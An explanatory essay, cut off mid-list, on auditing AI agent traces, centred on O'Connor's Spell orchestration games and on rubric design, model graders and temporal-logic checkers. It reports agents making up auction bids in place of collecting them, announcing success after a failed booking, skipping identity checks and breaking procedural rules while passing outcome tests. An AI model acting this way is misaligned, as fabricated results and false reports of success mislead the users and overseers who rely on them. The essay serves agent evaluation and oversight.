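# Using a stronger model to audit whether an agent's program did what was intended

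## What a trace audit decides, shown on one published example

In a trace audit, a person or a model reads the record of an AI agent's run and decides whether the agent worked the way someone asked it to. An agent is a language model plus software that lets it act over several steps, such as running a command, reading a file or calling another model, and use each result to decide what to do next. Developers mostly judge agents by what they deliver. Researchers audit the trace when they want to know how the agent reached a result and can't tell from the result itself, even if it looks correct.

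It used to be easy to look up how most agents worked. After each model reply, a fixed program called the harness runs the tool that the model named, adds the result to the conversation and calls the model again. A developer can read the harness once and know the procedure of every run. Some newer systems let the model write part or all of this program itself, so each run may follow a program that nobody has seen. To find out how the agent worked, someone has to read the record of what the model wrote on that run and what happened when the code executed. A single research paper can draw on more than a thousand such records, and a stronger model now often reads them.

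*Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (O'Connor, 2026) reports an audit of this kind that is small enough to follow in detail. Luke O'Connor posted the paper in May 2026 and revised it for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2026. The paper studies agents whose harness imposes no procedure. Whatever the model writes is a program, and the system runs it. O'Connor built a programming language for this called Spell, a dialect of Lisp whose central operation is the self-call. In a self-call, a running program sends text to the model, the model continues the text, and the system evaluates the result as a program and returns the value to the caller. A self-call is an ordinary expression, so a program can direct a group of model calls by putting self-calls inside loops, conditions or functions.

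O'Connor describes agents in general as machines that move between states. A function *p* turns the current state *s* into a prompt *p(s)*, and the model returns a completion *c*. A function *h* then computes the next state, *h(s, c)*, unless the machine halts or runs forever without calling the model again. In an ordinary agent, the developer has written the agent's procedure into *h*. In O'Connor's arrangement, *h* does little more than execute *c*, so the model writes the procedure in its completion and can change it each time.

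The execution trace is the ordered record of a run: the code the model generated, the model calls and tool calls that code made, the messages, the results and the errors. The command-line tool in *Spell*, lukejoconnor's public code repository, has an option to record one. OpenAI's developer documentation page *Trace grading* defines a trace slightly more broadly, as an "end-to-end log of decisions, tool calls, and reasoning steps". The reasoning steps may be missing, because with some model providers Spell permits hidden reasoning that never becomes part of the program. An auditor may then see every call an agent made without seeing why it made them.

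A trace can also hold more than one program for the same job. When a program throws an error, Spell sends the model the error message and asks it to recover, and the model writes a replacement. If a loop fails at its fifth model call, the four completed calls stay in the trace alongside whatever the replacement does. The auditor then has to decide which attempt to judge.

### Three games with a prescribed way of working

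O'Connor looked at procedure because runs on ordinary benchmark tasks left it unclear whether GPT-5.4, the OpenAI model in most of the experiments, was unable to direct other model calls or just did not do so unprompted. On those tasks it wrote unadventurous programs that took one step, looked at the result, and then took another. In 1,125 traces from two coding benchmarks, it never wrote out the basic self-call itself, and reached it only through ready-made functions that fetch a tool result and continue. So O'Connor devised three "orchestration games", toy tasks that imitate arrangements people might want in practice, and had GPT-5.4 play each one eight times at medium reasoning effort.

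Every game came with an intended pattern, which describes how the program has to work rather than what it has to return.

In the simplest task, the auction, the agent must return a report on a sealed-bid auction for a painting. It must ask three independent bidders, each a separate self-call, for one whole number between 100 and 1000, then list the bids and name the winner or a tie. In a representative program, the agent prepared three bidder prompts, issued the three calls in a single expression and declared the winner on a later turn. The bidders' independence matters here because Spell allows later calls in such an expression to use the results of earlier ones, so a program could easily show the second bidder the first bid. In the fragment O'Connor prints, each call receives only a prompt that the program had named before any bids existed.

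The relay is a game of telephone with eight steps. It starts from the sentence "The museum closes at five because the winter storm is approaching." The program must loop over the relay numbers 1 to 8. At each number it passes the latest wording to a fresh self-call, with a request to reword the message and keep its meaning, and the reply becomes the message for the next step. At the end the agent returns the opening sentence, all eight wordings and the final one. O'Connor's prompt forbids the agent to do any of the rewording itself, and also forbids Spell's separate features for agents that run side by side. Stripped of Lisp, the pattern looks like this:

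```
message = opening
for k = 1 to 8:
    message = fresh_call("reword, keep the meaning", message)
    add message to the report
```

In Spell, "fresh" means that a called model gets its own environment. The model neither inherits nor changes the caller's variables, and it receives only the text the program gives it. The fifth relay's prompt contains the wording passed to it, but nothing about the first three relays unless the program included it. Its input is the same whether a loop called it or the program listed eight calls one by one.

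In twenty questions (shortened to eight turns), the agent's program acts as host. It picks an ordinary animal and keeps the answer out of all prompts to the guessers. On each turn, it gives a fresh guesser the public transcript so far and requests one yes-or-no question or a guess. The host answers truthfully and adds the question and answer to the transcript. The game ends when someone guesses correctly or after eight turns. One representative program began by storing the word "cat" and an empty transcript in separate variables, then called a guesser with only the rules and the transcript. Because a called model sees only its prompt, an auditor can check whether the secret leaked by reading at most eight prompts. Truthfulness is a separate requirement, because a program with the correct structure can still ruin the game by hiding a cat and answering "no" to a question about fur.

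### The verdicts of GPT-5.5

O'Connor had GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model, audit the traces. Here, the audited agent is GPT-5.4 with its Spell software, the auditor is GPT-5.5, and the verdict is the auditor's judgement on a trace. GPT-5.5 scored whether the generated programs implemented the intended pattern and whether all players followed the rules of the game. Separately from the audit, O'Connor gives the number of runs in which the agent returned a plausible report.

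| Game | Intended pattern | Plausible reports | Verdicts of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sealed-bid auction | Three independent bidders, one self-call each | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 pass |
| Telephone relay | A fixed loop over eight fresh self-calls | 7 of 8 | 4 of 8 approximate pass |
| Twenty questions | A host with a hidden answer, and fresh guessers who see only the public transcript | 7 of 8 | 7 of 8 pass |

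In the relay row, seven runs ended in a plausible report, but GPT-5.5 passed only four traces, even counting approximate passes. At least three runs therefore produced a report that looked right and a trace that failed the audit. O'Connor describes the four that passed as having roughly used the intended loop. One of them was weaker because it carried out one relay as a setup step before looping over the rest. There is no account of what the other four runs did.

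An agent could produce a good report without following the pattern, though. It could write the eight wordings itself, against the explicit instruction, or ask for eight paraphrases in a single model call. Either way, the report would contain an opening sentence about a museum, eight variations and a final version, and no reader could tell it from the product of a real relay. Language models reword sentences easily, so the finished text carries almost no information about how it was produced.

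The same is true of the auction, where the numbers happen to agree. Three whole numbers between 100 and 1000 are even easier to make up than eight paraphrases, so without the eight traces, the eight plausible reports would be very weak evidence that the auctions were run as intended. In O'Connor's second experiment, which used concurrent agents and awarded full, partial or no credit, some programs did make up bids instead of collecting them from the bidders. In twenty questions, both columns show seven, but these may not be the same seven runs. One run could have followed the pattern faithfully and returned nothing usable, while another returned a neat transcript of a game in which the host had given away the answer. O'Connor gives only totals, so as few as six runs may have succeeded on both measures.

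GPT-5.5 also scored the pattern and the players together. The audited agent wrote the program, but the players are separate model calls, and the program cannot guarantee that they follow its instructions. If the loop runs correctly but the sixth relay changes "five" to "six", the pattern is present but a player has broken the rule about preserving meaning. If the agent instead writes all the rewordings itself and preserves the meaning in each, the pattern is absent. Somebody who wants to know whether GPT-5.4 can write orchestration programs should care much more about the second case, but both traces fall short under a joint verdict, and the totals do not distinguish them.

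The word "approximate" appears only in the relay row, where it covers all four passing traces. O'Connor prints a fragment of one of them as a representative "clean" example. The fragment loops from 1 to 8, gives each fresh call the current wording, carries the reply forward and returns everything the prompt required, with no visible departure from the pattern. Either the label describes the group loosely, or the trace departed from the pattern outside the fragment. O'Connor drops the qualification in the main text and counts eight auctions, four relays and seven games of twenty questions as having succeeded. A reader who stops before the appendix will take the four relays for the same kind of success as the eight auctions.

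### Judging a result and judging a procedure

An outcome test compares what the agent returned or left behind with what the task required. O'Connor's paper also includes many of these. One is Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks with hidden tests that inspect the files at the end of a run or the behaviour of the finished program. With Spell at medium effort, GPT-5.4 resolved 36 of 80 tasks. In the notation above, a run is a sequence of states and completions. An outcome test uses only the end of that sequence, so two runs that end alike get the same score even if their earlier steps differed. A trace audit takes the whole sequence as input and can distinguish them. OpenAI makes much the same distinction between trace grading and "black-box evaluations", and recommends trace grading for finding out why an agent succeeds or fails.

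One of O'Connor's side experiments shows how far an agent's results and its intended behavior can diverge on real tasks. O'Connor took 32 problems from SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark of faults in public software projects, and added a reminder to the prompt that told GPT-5.4 to act as a coordinator, split each task into parts, and carry out some explicit orchestration step even where the fault looked local. The agent solved 20 of the 32, which seems fine as a result, but O'Connor searched the 29 completed traces for the commands that start a helper agent and found none.

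Even that search does not quite settle whether the agent disobeyed, because the reminder listed parallel reading of files and a fresh start from a summary, as well as helper agents, as acceptable ways to orchestrate. GPT-5.4 very often batched several file operations into one turn in its ordinary benchmark runs, so some of the 29 traces may well have complied with the reminder as worded. Someone has to decide what the agent was supposed to do before the number of helper agents can show whether it disobeyed.

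A trace audit can also suggest that an agent did its job when the outcome test recorded a failure. On AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate simulated apps, O'Connor went through 13 tasks that a rival agent had solved and the Spell agent had not. In three of them, the traces showed that the Spell agent appeared to have carried out the requested action, and the recorded failure seemed to come from how the task registered as complete or from the benchmark's scoring.

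The right kind of judgement depends on what the result is for. If a program fixes a software fault and passes a good set of tests, most users will not mind that it reached the fix by an unexpected route, and an auditor who insisted on a prescribed route would penalize a good repair. But the results of the games have little value apart from the procedure. The highest of three bids is useful to the seller only if the bidders did not see each other's numbers, and guessing the animal in four turns shows skill only if the answer was not in the prompt. The same is true of much of what people want from groups of models. A second opinion, for example, is worth having only if the second model formed it without seeing the first one's answer.

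### When the auditor is wrong

An auditor can misread a trace, so measuring its mistakes requires a reference label. This is the verdict treated as correct when someone tests a grader (a human rater or a model auditor), usually because several people have read the trace and agreed on it. A false pass is a pass given to a trace that the reference label marks as failed, and a false fail is a fail given to a trace that the reference label marks as passed.

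For a false pass in the relay, take the short program above and change one word, so that each call receives the opening sentence where it should receive the latest message:

```
for k = 1 to 8:
    message = fresh_call("reword, keep the meaning", opening)
    add message to the report
```

Nothing passes from one relay to the next, so eight models each reword the same sentence, and the "final wording" is just the eighth attempt. The program still loops from 1 to 8, makes eight fresh calls and reports eight wordings. An auditor that checked only those features might well pass the trace, though people who checked the prompts of the individual calls would fail it.

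A false fail can come from the opposite habit of looking for a familiar code structure. Spell allows recursive functions, so an agent could write one that asks relay *k* to reword the message and then calls itself on relay *k* + 1 with the reply, until it has done all eight. The code would contain no loop command, but it would behave like a loop and pass on every message in the right order. Human raters would presumably accept it as the deterministic loop that the prompt called for, so an auditor that failed it for not containing the word "loop" would be wrong by their label.

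The trace with the setup step shows that a reference label depends on how strictly the people who set it read the prompt. The prompt asks for a loop over relay numbers 1 to 8. If they require exactly that, the trace fails because one relay took place outside the loop, and GPT-5.5's approximate pass is a false pass. If they require only an unbroken chain of eight fresh calls, the trace passes and the same approximate pass is correct.

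O'Connor has no reference labels for the games, and the paper reports no second grader or human check of the verdicts. It includes the prompts for all three games and fragments of several programs, but not the instructions that GPT-5.5 received for the audit. The conference checklist refers readers to the appendix for prompts, but the appendix on the games has only the game prompts. The audit prompt may be in the separate repository that O'Connor points to, which has the code for running the evaluations. The remarks that one relay trace is weaker and another is clean suggest that somebody looked at those traces closely, though the remarks could also come from the auditor's own notes.

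This leaves 19 passing verdicts in 24 runs, with no way to estimate how many are false passes, or how many of the other five are false fails. This weakens O'Connor's argument less than it may seem to, because the argument is that strong models can write such programs even though they seldom choose to, and a few genuine cases are enough to show that. Anyone who reads a little Lisp can see that the printed relay loop does what the prompt required, without relying on GPT-5.5's verdict. How often GPT-5.4 manages this is a separate claim. The figure of four in eight depends on GPT-5.5 having read all eight traces correctly, and eight trials can establish little in any case.

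## Writing the intended pattern as criteria

O'Connor summarizes the relay's intended pattern in one line as a deterministic relay loop over fresh self-calls. Two careful readers could accept that summary and still disagree about whether the trace in which one relay ran before the loop fits it. Whoever wants the audit can avoid this by breaking the pattern into criteria before anyone grades a trace. A criterion is one condition that a trace either meets or does not. A rubric is the full set of criteria, plus the rule for reaching a verdict from them.

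### A rubric for the relay

The first step is to work out what each word requires of the program. "Relay" means that one model's reply becomes the next model's message. "Loop" means that the repetition is in the program. "Deterministic" is less clear, but it most naturally means that code sets which call comes next, and the audited agent gets no extra turn between relays to reconsider. "Calls" gives no number, but O'Connor's game prompt specifies eight. The prompt's two bans and its list of what the report should contain also become criteria.

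For each commitment, whoever writes the rubric looks for the part of the trace that would show whether the program kept it. "Fresh" needs care because a called model can't see the caller's variables, but its prompt can still contain earlier text. O'Connor includes a function, `!extend`, that makes a self-call with the whole program so far as its prompt. A relay that used it would be making genuine self-calls, but each call could see every earlier wording. The auditor therefore has to read the prompts as well as the function names.

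The criterion should be worded to require that each relay's prompt contain no wording from the chain except the previous one. "Each relay receives only the previous wording" is too strict, because it would fail the program that O'Connor prints as a clean example, whose prompts also contain the relay's number and some formatting instructions. The game prompt doesn't explicitly rule out earlier wordings. In twenty questions, O'Connor tells the agent to pass on "only the public transcript", but the relay prompt has no "only". The condition still belongs in the rubric, since a game of telephone has little point if the players can read the earlier messages, but it is the rubric author's interpretation of the prompt rather than a quotation from it.

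| Criterion | Kind | Evidence in the trace |
|---|---|---|
| Eight self-calls supply the wordings, one each | Count | The model calls and their replies |
| Each relay is a new self-call, not a continuation of the main program | Separation of information | The opening of each prompt |
| No relay's prompt contains a wording from the chain other than the latest | Separation of information | The full text of all eight prompts |
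| The message in each prompt matches the previous reply word for word (for relay 1, the opening sentence) | Origin of a value | Each reply beside the next prompt |
| One loop in the program makes all eight calls | Presence | The generated code |
| The audited agent writes none of the wordings itself | Prohibition | Everything the agent wrote, beside the eight replies |
| The program does not use the concurrent-agent features | Prohibition | All the generated code |
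| Every wording in the report matches the reply of the relay it names | Origin of a value | The report beside the eight replies |

A trace passes if it meets all eight criteria. The faulty program that sends the opening sentence to every relay fails, even if its loop is well written, because the message in the second prompt is not the first relay's reply. The trace with the setup relay fails only the loop criterion. Under these criteria, O'Connor's count for the relay would be at most three, even if GPT-5.5 read the other passing traces correctly. Someone who only wants to know whether GPT-5.4 can chain model calls could reasonably relax the loop criterion and count four.

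If the auditor also judges the players, as GPT-5.5 did, another criterion should check that each reply preserves the meaning of the message it received. This criterion should have a separate verdict so that a player's mistake does not count against the program.

### What settles each kind of criterion

An auditor can confirm that something happened from one clear instance, but to check a count it has to find every instance and decide which ones qualify. If the loop breaks at the fifth call and a replacement program starts over, the trace holds at least twelve completed relay calls, including four from the abandoned run. The criterion above counts only calls that supply the wordings, so those four don't affect the count.

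The order of events can be read from their positions in the trace. The relay needs no criterion for order, since a program can't pass on a reply that doesn't exist yet. Twenty questions needs one because a host who chose the animal late could pick one that fitted the answers already given. In O'Connor's representative program, the line that stores "cat" comes before the first call to a guesser, so the program meets this criterion. Engineers sometimes write such conditions in temporal logic, a formal language for statements like "A always comes before B".

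Separation and prohibition criteria are met only if something never happened, so the auditor has to read every place where it could have. If the trace stored only the first 200 characters of each prompt, the auditor could count the calls but couldn't determine what the models had seen. To check where a value came from, the auditor mainly needs to compare two places in the trace.

Dücker, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Verifying Agents in Rubric-Graded Environments*, arrived at similar categories by starting from existing rubrics for investment-banking tasks, in which agents produce spreadsheets and presentations. The researchers generated descriptions of what a grader would need to do to check each criterion, grouped the descriptions into nine abilities, and then sorted the 2,464 criteria in a later version of the rubrics by the main ability each required. Checking that the prescribed parts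 are there accounted for 13.1% of the criteria, tracing a value between two places for 9.2%, and checking dates and sequence for 5.0%. The largest group, at 21.2%, was recalculating a figure from its inputs. None of the nine abilities concerns who could see what. This makes sense for rubrics that judge finished work, since a spreadsheet doesn't show whether one analyst had read another's answer, but it makes them poor templates for auditing a relay or an auction.

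Dücker and colleagues also found criteria that a grader can't apply from their text alone, such as those that rely on accounting conventions. Their grader receives this background knowledge through a separate channel. An auditor of Spell programs also needs background knowledge, because a model that doesn't know what `!extend` passes on could understand the relay criteria and still miss the leak.

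### Repairing bad criteria

The relay rubric follows four rules, each of which is easy to break: every criterion has one condition, that condition can be checked in the trace, its trigger is stated, and what is essential is decided beforehand.

| Rule | Bad version | Repaired version |
|---|---|---|
| One condition | The program makes eight fresh calls in a loop and passes each wording on. | Separate criteria for the number of calls, the freshness, the loop and the handover. |
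| Observable | The agent understands that the relays are independent. | No relay's prompt contains a wording from the chain other than the latest. |
| Trigger stated | The program handles failed relays properly. | If a relay call returns no wording, the program calls a model again for the same relay number before going on. If no call fails, the criterion does not apply. |
| Essential or incidental | The program uses a clean loop. | Essential: one loop makes all eight calls. Incidental: the loop is a loop command and not a recursive function. |

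A grader who finds three of the four conditions in the first bad version has no good answer. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) offers some evidence that this matters. Three model judges agreed with human experts 89–98% of the time when the experts judged that a response violated a rubric item, but only 22–49% of the time when the experts judged an item satisfied, probably because the two sides treated partly fulfilled items differently. Splitting the criterion leaves much less room for that disagreement. *Autorubric* (2026), which describes a software framework for rubric grading, also uses a separate model call for each criterion, so that a good impression on one does not affect the grading of the others. Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, dropped about 6% of their source rubrics as ambiguous or unverifiable,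 some of them because they combined several independent conditions.

Repeated grading provides some of the evidence for using observable conditions as criteria. In *AdaRubric* (Ding, 2026), a model generated rubrics from task descriptions and scored the same agent runs three times. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, consistency between the repeat scores was 0.91 for the accuracy of tool use and 0.88 for how fully the agent's queries covered the task, compared with 0.79 for plain "correctness". All the scores came from one evaluator, which could be consistently wrong, but a criterion is of little use if the evaluator scores the same trace differently each time.

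A precise trigger can still flag acceptable behavior. *When Evaluators Cry Wolf* (2026) describes a model grader at MagicSchool, an education company, that looks for flattery in chatbot replies. One of its triggers was three or more phrases of praise in a short span. That is easy to check, but an encouraging reply to a pupil may well contain three kind phrases. The revised rubric flags a reply only if it unambiguously fits a described category of excessive praise and the praise dominates the reply. The relay equivalent would be to fail any trace with more than eight calls, which would penalize a program for retrying a relay that returned nothing.

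Another choice to make beforehand is whether an error should count against a run if the agent recovers from it. In the concurrent version of the games, O'Connor gave full credit only to runs without any Spell errors. One game of twenty questions got partial credit because the guesser first addressed its host by a name that did not exist, though it corrected itself at once and went on to guess the animal. The rule was strict but explicit, so readers who find it too strict can see how it affected the results.

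Even a well-formed criterion may be too easy to satisfy. "The report contains eight different wordings" is observable and has one condition, but an agent could meet it by making up all eight. *Rubricon* (2026) presents a system that searches for such gaps by generating responses intended to satisfy the current rubric, looking for defects in them and turning those defects into new criteria. The system also removes criteria that weak or evasive responses can satisfy. A person can look for gaps in the relay's criteria in a few minutes by trying to write a program that meets all of them but is not a relay.

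### Taking criteria from the agent's own instructions

An auditor with hundreds of different tasks to check will not want to write every rubric by hand. *Willful Disobedience* (Sharma, Barke and Zorn, 2026) presents AgentPex, a tool that draws the criteria from the instructions the agent was given. A model reads the developer's standing instructions and the tool descriptions, and extracts only concrete rules that the text states directly. If it finds none of a given type, it returns an empty list. Output rules cover what the agent tells the user, transition rules cover the order and combination of actions, and argument rules cover the values the agent may pass to a tool. Forbidden edges are pairs of tool calls that must not follow each other. The model also uses the user's request to predict a plan of tool calls and a final state.

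Further model calls then check the trace, roughly one for each type of rule. Each makes a checklist, finds the evidence, counts violations and gives a score from 0 to 100. The overall score is a weighted average, but it can't exceed the lowest score among the evaluators marked critical, so a high score for politeness can't make up for a failed core requirement.

In one trace, a customer asks an airline agent to find and cancel duplicate bookings among her seven reservations. The agent cancels the right two, and the benchmark gives it full marks. AgentPex gives it 85. Four times, the agent wrote to the user and called a tool in the same message, which its instructions forbade, and it never looked up the bookings again to confirm the cancellations. The confirmation step comes from the predicted plan rather than a rule quoted from the instructions, so the restriction to explicit rules does not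 cover everything that AgentPex scores.

Sharma and colleagues ran the tool on 424 traces from τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for airlines, shops and telephone companies. The agents were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, all old models by now, and GPT-5 mini did both the extraction and the checking. Of 58 Claude traces with a perfect outcome score, 48 broke at least one procedural rule. Breaches of the ban on combining text with a tool call made up 449 of the 723 recorded violations and occurred in 128 of the 140 Claude traces. A developer who regarded that rule as a matter of style would count far fewer violations. Violations that would worry most companies were much rarer. In seven cases, for example, o4-mini changed an account without first verifying the customer's identity. Sharma and colleagues ask how a designer should separate binding instructions from advice,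 and suggest marking the difference in the instructions.

The evidence that AgentPex extracts and applies rules correctly is limited. People checked 13 flagged violations and found no false alarms, but they could see the tool's verdicts, and only two of the traces they reviewed had no flagged violations, so the check barely measured how often the tool misses violations. Of ten extracted rules, nine fully matched the instructions. The tenth omitted the condition under which it applied, another case of a missing trigger. The output-rule score modestly predicted task failure. Given one failed and one successful trace, it ranked the failed one lower about 68% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

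Sharma and colleagues point out that rules extracted from ordinary prose overlap, so an agent can lose points in several places for one mistake. The relay rubric has the same flaw. A relay that ran as a continuation of the main program would usually fail both separation criteria. The overlap doesn't change the result there, because failing one criterion is enough to fail the trace, but it would distort an average score.

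### A checklist from the manual

In *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs*, Shafique, Miller and Heymann (2026) used written criteria to audit finished programs. They had Claude Opus 4.8 agents rebuild ten standard Linux utilities from their manuals. One agent turned each manual into a feature checklist with an entry for every documented behaviour, and others designed and wrote the program. An auditing agent then started in a clean context, without the coding agent's history. It read the source, ran the program on selected inputs and compared the program with the checklist, the tests and the design documents.

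The auditor could return three verdicts. ACCEPT meant it had found no missing features or departures from the manual. KICK BACK returned the program with a list of faults to fix before another audit. ESCALATE sent a real ambiguity in the manual to a human. Trace audits could also use ESCALATE. An auditor judging the relay with the setup step against a vague rubric would do better to report that the rubric does not settle the case than to choose an interpretation without saying so.

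Even with the checklist, the audits missed some large faults. In the text viewer `less`, the program accepted eleven command-line options, stored them and never used them. The fault survived four rounds of audit, and the program passed 1,217 of its 1,221 tests. Some of the agents' tests checked only that the program accepted an option, not that the option changed anything. The build tool `make` went through more than 20 rounds, yet at first it could build little beyond a simple C program. Shafique and colleagues found the gaps by using it to build the Linux kernel and 17 other software packages. The auditors also reported faults that did not exist. One objected that `grep` accepted a negative limit on matching lines, which the manual allows. An agent changed this, and the next audit reversed the change. A fresh context keeps an auditor from inheriting the programmer's account of the work,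 but it doesn't make up for a checklist entry that is too weak.

### Learning the wording from labelled traces

If people already know which traces succeeded, they can use them to improve a rubric's text. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) does this with a method called RubricForge, which leaves the grading model unchanged. The model first grades a set of labelled traces using a general-purpose rubric. RubricForge then shows the model the traces it got wrong, with their true labels, and the model proposes a new rubric that describes the visible signs of success or failure. RubricForge keeps a new version if it does at least as well as the best so far on a second set of traces, and finally freezes the best one for use on new traces.

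Quinn and colleagues judge the result mainly by false passes, because a false pass releases a broken agent while a false fail only leads to a retry. False passes are a poor target on their own, since a grader that fails everything has none. On 62 unseen customer-service traces, 52 of which had failed, the grader gave nine false passes with the original rubric and six with the new one. That is a third fewer, though the paper describes it as about half as often. With either rubric, the grader recognized only two of the ten successful traces. If the two rubrics were equally good, chance would produce a gap as large as these three traces about one time in four (p = 0.248). On a second benchmark, with simulated shopping, false passes fell only from 23 to 22 of 47. The grader was also a small model with seven billion parameters, so a stronger auditor might benefit more from the new wording, or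 not at all.

The new rubric is readable, which is an advantage over retraining the grader, but it breaks several of the rules above. It treats repeated lookups of an order as a sign of failure, although an agent may have good reason to look twice, and it lets tool errors "reduce the score" without saying by how much. Without the criterion about tools, false passes fell from six to five. In one of the three traces that made the difference, a booking failed because the payment did not add up, and the agent announced success anyway. The new rubric correctly failed the trace, but the main criterion reported for the verdict was authentication, a wrong reason that is little help to somebody trying to repair the agent.

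Labels still seem to add something that careful editing does not. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) had a model clarify a rubric without seeing any labels. Model judges then agreed more with one another, but no more with people. An audit of procedure also needs labels that are about procedure. Quinn and colleagues took their labels from the benchmark's check of the final result, so their rubric describes the signs of a completed request. To improve the relay rubric this way, somebody would have to read the prompts in many relay traces and label the traces by hand.

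### Criteria that change during grading

People who grade by hand also revise their criteria, often without meaning to. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners grade the output of a model that extracted names from tweets. The participants needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they worked out those criteria by grading. Shankar and colleagues called this criteria drift. Some participants added criteria when they saw a new kind of bad output, and others reinterpreted the criteria they had. For example, two participants began by rejecting any output that contained something other than a proper noun, but after seeing how often this happened, they wanted to require only that most of the entries be proper nouns. One participant gave bad grades to outputs they no longer thought were bad, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

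*Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) describes similar revisions and raises the question of whether they are real improvements or just fit the outputs people happened to see. Both are possible in the relay. A grader who sees the setup step for the first time in a trace may realize that the loop criterion was vague, which is useful to learn, but one who has just failed four traces in a row may also find reasons to be generous with the fifth.

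A criterion can drift even if nobody edits it. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure this drift in rubrics used as training signals. The grader scores a fixed set of responses at the start and again later, and the drift is 1 minus the correlation between the two sets of scores. The same test would suit an audit that switches to a newer auditor model. O'Connor used GPT-5.5 for the first set of games and GPT-5.6 Sol for the concurrent ones, with a different scoring rule, so the two sets of results aren't directly comparable. Correlation doesn't detect a uniform shift in scores, however. If the new auditor takes ten points off every trace, the correlation is still 1 and the measured drift is zero, so it is worth comparing the verdicts directly as well.

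The usual remedy is to revise the criteria on pilot traces and then freeze them. Peng and colleagues had their human graders label a pilot set first, then answered the questions that came up and revised the guideline before the final labelling began. For the relay, two people could separately apply the draft rubric to a few extra runs and a few deliberately broken programs, then rewrite any criterion on which they differed. The pilot runs should stay out of the final count, because the rubric has already been fitted to them. They need not cost much. The 16 concurrent-game runs of GPT-5.4 with saved usage data cost $7.74 in total.

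Some surprises will still turn up after the pilot. Shankar and colleagues compare this to teachers adjusting a marking scheme as they see more student mistakes, and then re-marking earlier papers. If the setup relay first appeared during the real audit, the auditor would have to apply the revised loop criterion to all eight traces, including those that had already passed, and O'Connor could report the count under both versions.

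## Criteria that code can check without a model

A program that checks a criterion gives the same verdict on the same trace every time, and rerunning it takes little compute. A model may change its verdict between runs, and rechecking traces by hand is tedious. But a program can only check criteria that reduce to exact questions about recorded events, such as how many calls there were, which came first and whether two pieces of text match.

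### The trace as a list of calls

*AgentLTL* (Elkoussy and Perez, 2026) defines a trace as a finite sequence of calls, each with a name, arguments, a result and a position. For one step of the relay, the name is "self-call", the argument is the prompt, the result is the reply, and the position is the call's place in the run. Code can count the calls with a given name, compare positions, search the arguments for forbidden text, or compare the result of one call with the argument of a later one.

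A Spell trace needs some preparation before code can check it, because the program the agent wrote and the message it sends on a later turn to announce the auction's winner are not calls. Whoever builds the checker has to decide what counts as an announcement (declaring a tie presumably does) and add it to the sequence as an event.

Giving each call a single position also hides the time between a request and its reply. This makes no difference when calls run one at a time, but in O'Connor's concurrent games a bidder could receive its prompt before the announcement and reply after it. Logging requests and replies as separate events solves the problem. Khan and Kumar K S (2026) did this in *Soei* for 45 real sessions with coding agents on one developer's computer. Of 3,548 requests to edit a file, 40 never succeeded, and a checker that looked only at requests would have counted those 40 as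 edits.

### One rule for the auction

Temporal logic adds a few operators to ordinary logic: always, eventually, next, until. In the auction, the program should announce no winner until all three bids have arrived. As a rule about each bidder *i*, this is:

```
for every i in {1, 2, 3}:   (not announce) W bid(i)
```

Here *announce* is true at a position where the program names a winner or a tie, and *bid(i)* is true where a self-call to bidder *i* returns a whole number between 100 and 1000. W stands for "weak until". *A* W *B* holds on a finite trace if *B* is true at some position and *A* is true at every position before it, or if *A* is true all the way to the end. The checker expands "for every *i*" into three rules, and the trace must satisfy all of them. Suppose the trace looks like this:

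```
0   self-call to bidder 1    result: 420
1   self-call to bidder 2    result: 610
2   announce bidder 2
3   self-call to bidder 3    result: 700
```

The rule holds for bidders 1 and 2, whose bids arrive before the announcement. It fails for bidder 3, whose bid arrives at position 3, after the announcement at position 2. The checker can report the bidder and the position, so a person can find the fault in seconds. A program that makes up three bids and announces a winner also breaks the rule, because *bid(i)* is true only of a reply from a self-call.

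Ordinary "until" requires *B* to happen eventually, so it would fail a run that crashed after the first bid and announced nothing. Weak "until" passes that run because nobody announced a winner too early. The auction was still not successful, so the rubric also needs a rule that the program eventually announces a result.

It is easy to write a rule that an agent can satisfy by doing nothing. In one experiment, Elkoussy and Perez required every identifier, file path and number in an agent's answer to appear in the output of some tool. When they told the agents to answer only from retrieved evidence, more answers satisfied the rule, but for the larger models most of the improvement came from refusals, which contain nothing to check.

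The bidders' independence is harder to express. Strictly, it means that bidder 2's reply did not depend on bidder 1's bid. To establish that, an auditor would have to compare runs in which bidder 1 bid differently. Elkoussy and Perez acknowledge that their language can't express such conditions because it describes one trace at a time. In Spell, a called model sees only its prompt, so code can search bidder 2's prompt for bidder 1's bid. But if bidder 1 offers 100, the search will find "100" in bidder 2's instruction to choose a number between 100 and 1000. It is safer to check that the program had fixed all three prompts before the first bid arrived.

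### How much of the order to prescribe

The auction rule leaves the order of the bidders open. Rules that software derives from a model run tend to be stricter. For their main benchmark, Elkoussy and Perez devised 12 kinds of procedure, with loops, branches and lists to work through, using simple arithmetic tools. A Python function carries out each procedure correctly, and the software turns the resulting trace into six groups of rules. They cover the choice of branch, arguments stated in the prompt, the overall sequence, the order of particular pairs of calls, the number of calls, and the exact arguments, including values computed along the way. Each rule has a weight *w*, and the score is

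```
score = 1 − (total w of violated rules) / (total w of all rules)
```

A rule about the overall sequence of calls has a weight of 4, and a rule about exact arguments has a weight of 1, so an early arithmetic error does not ruin the whole score. The sequence rule allows extra calls as long as the prescribed ones occur in the right order. The weights are a matter of choice, and for an audit the list of violated rules is more useful than the score.

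Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *AgentOrch*, allow no extra calls. Their benchmark contains 650 office procedures taken from real automated workflows, which move data between services such as Slack and Salesforce. Each procedure has a reference workflow, and the researchers run it under several sets of inputs and conditions, 3,220 in all. They score an agent's trace on five yes-or-no components:

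- Tool selection: the agent called the same tools as the reference, the same number of times.
- Tool order: the sequence of tool names is identical to the reference sequence.
- Tool execution: selection and order are both correct, and no call failed unexpectedly.
- Required arguments: the values passed to the tools match the reference.
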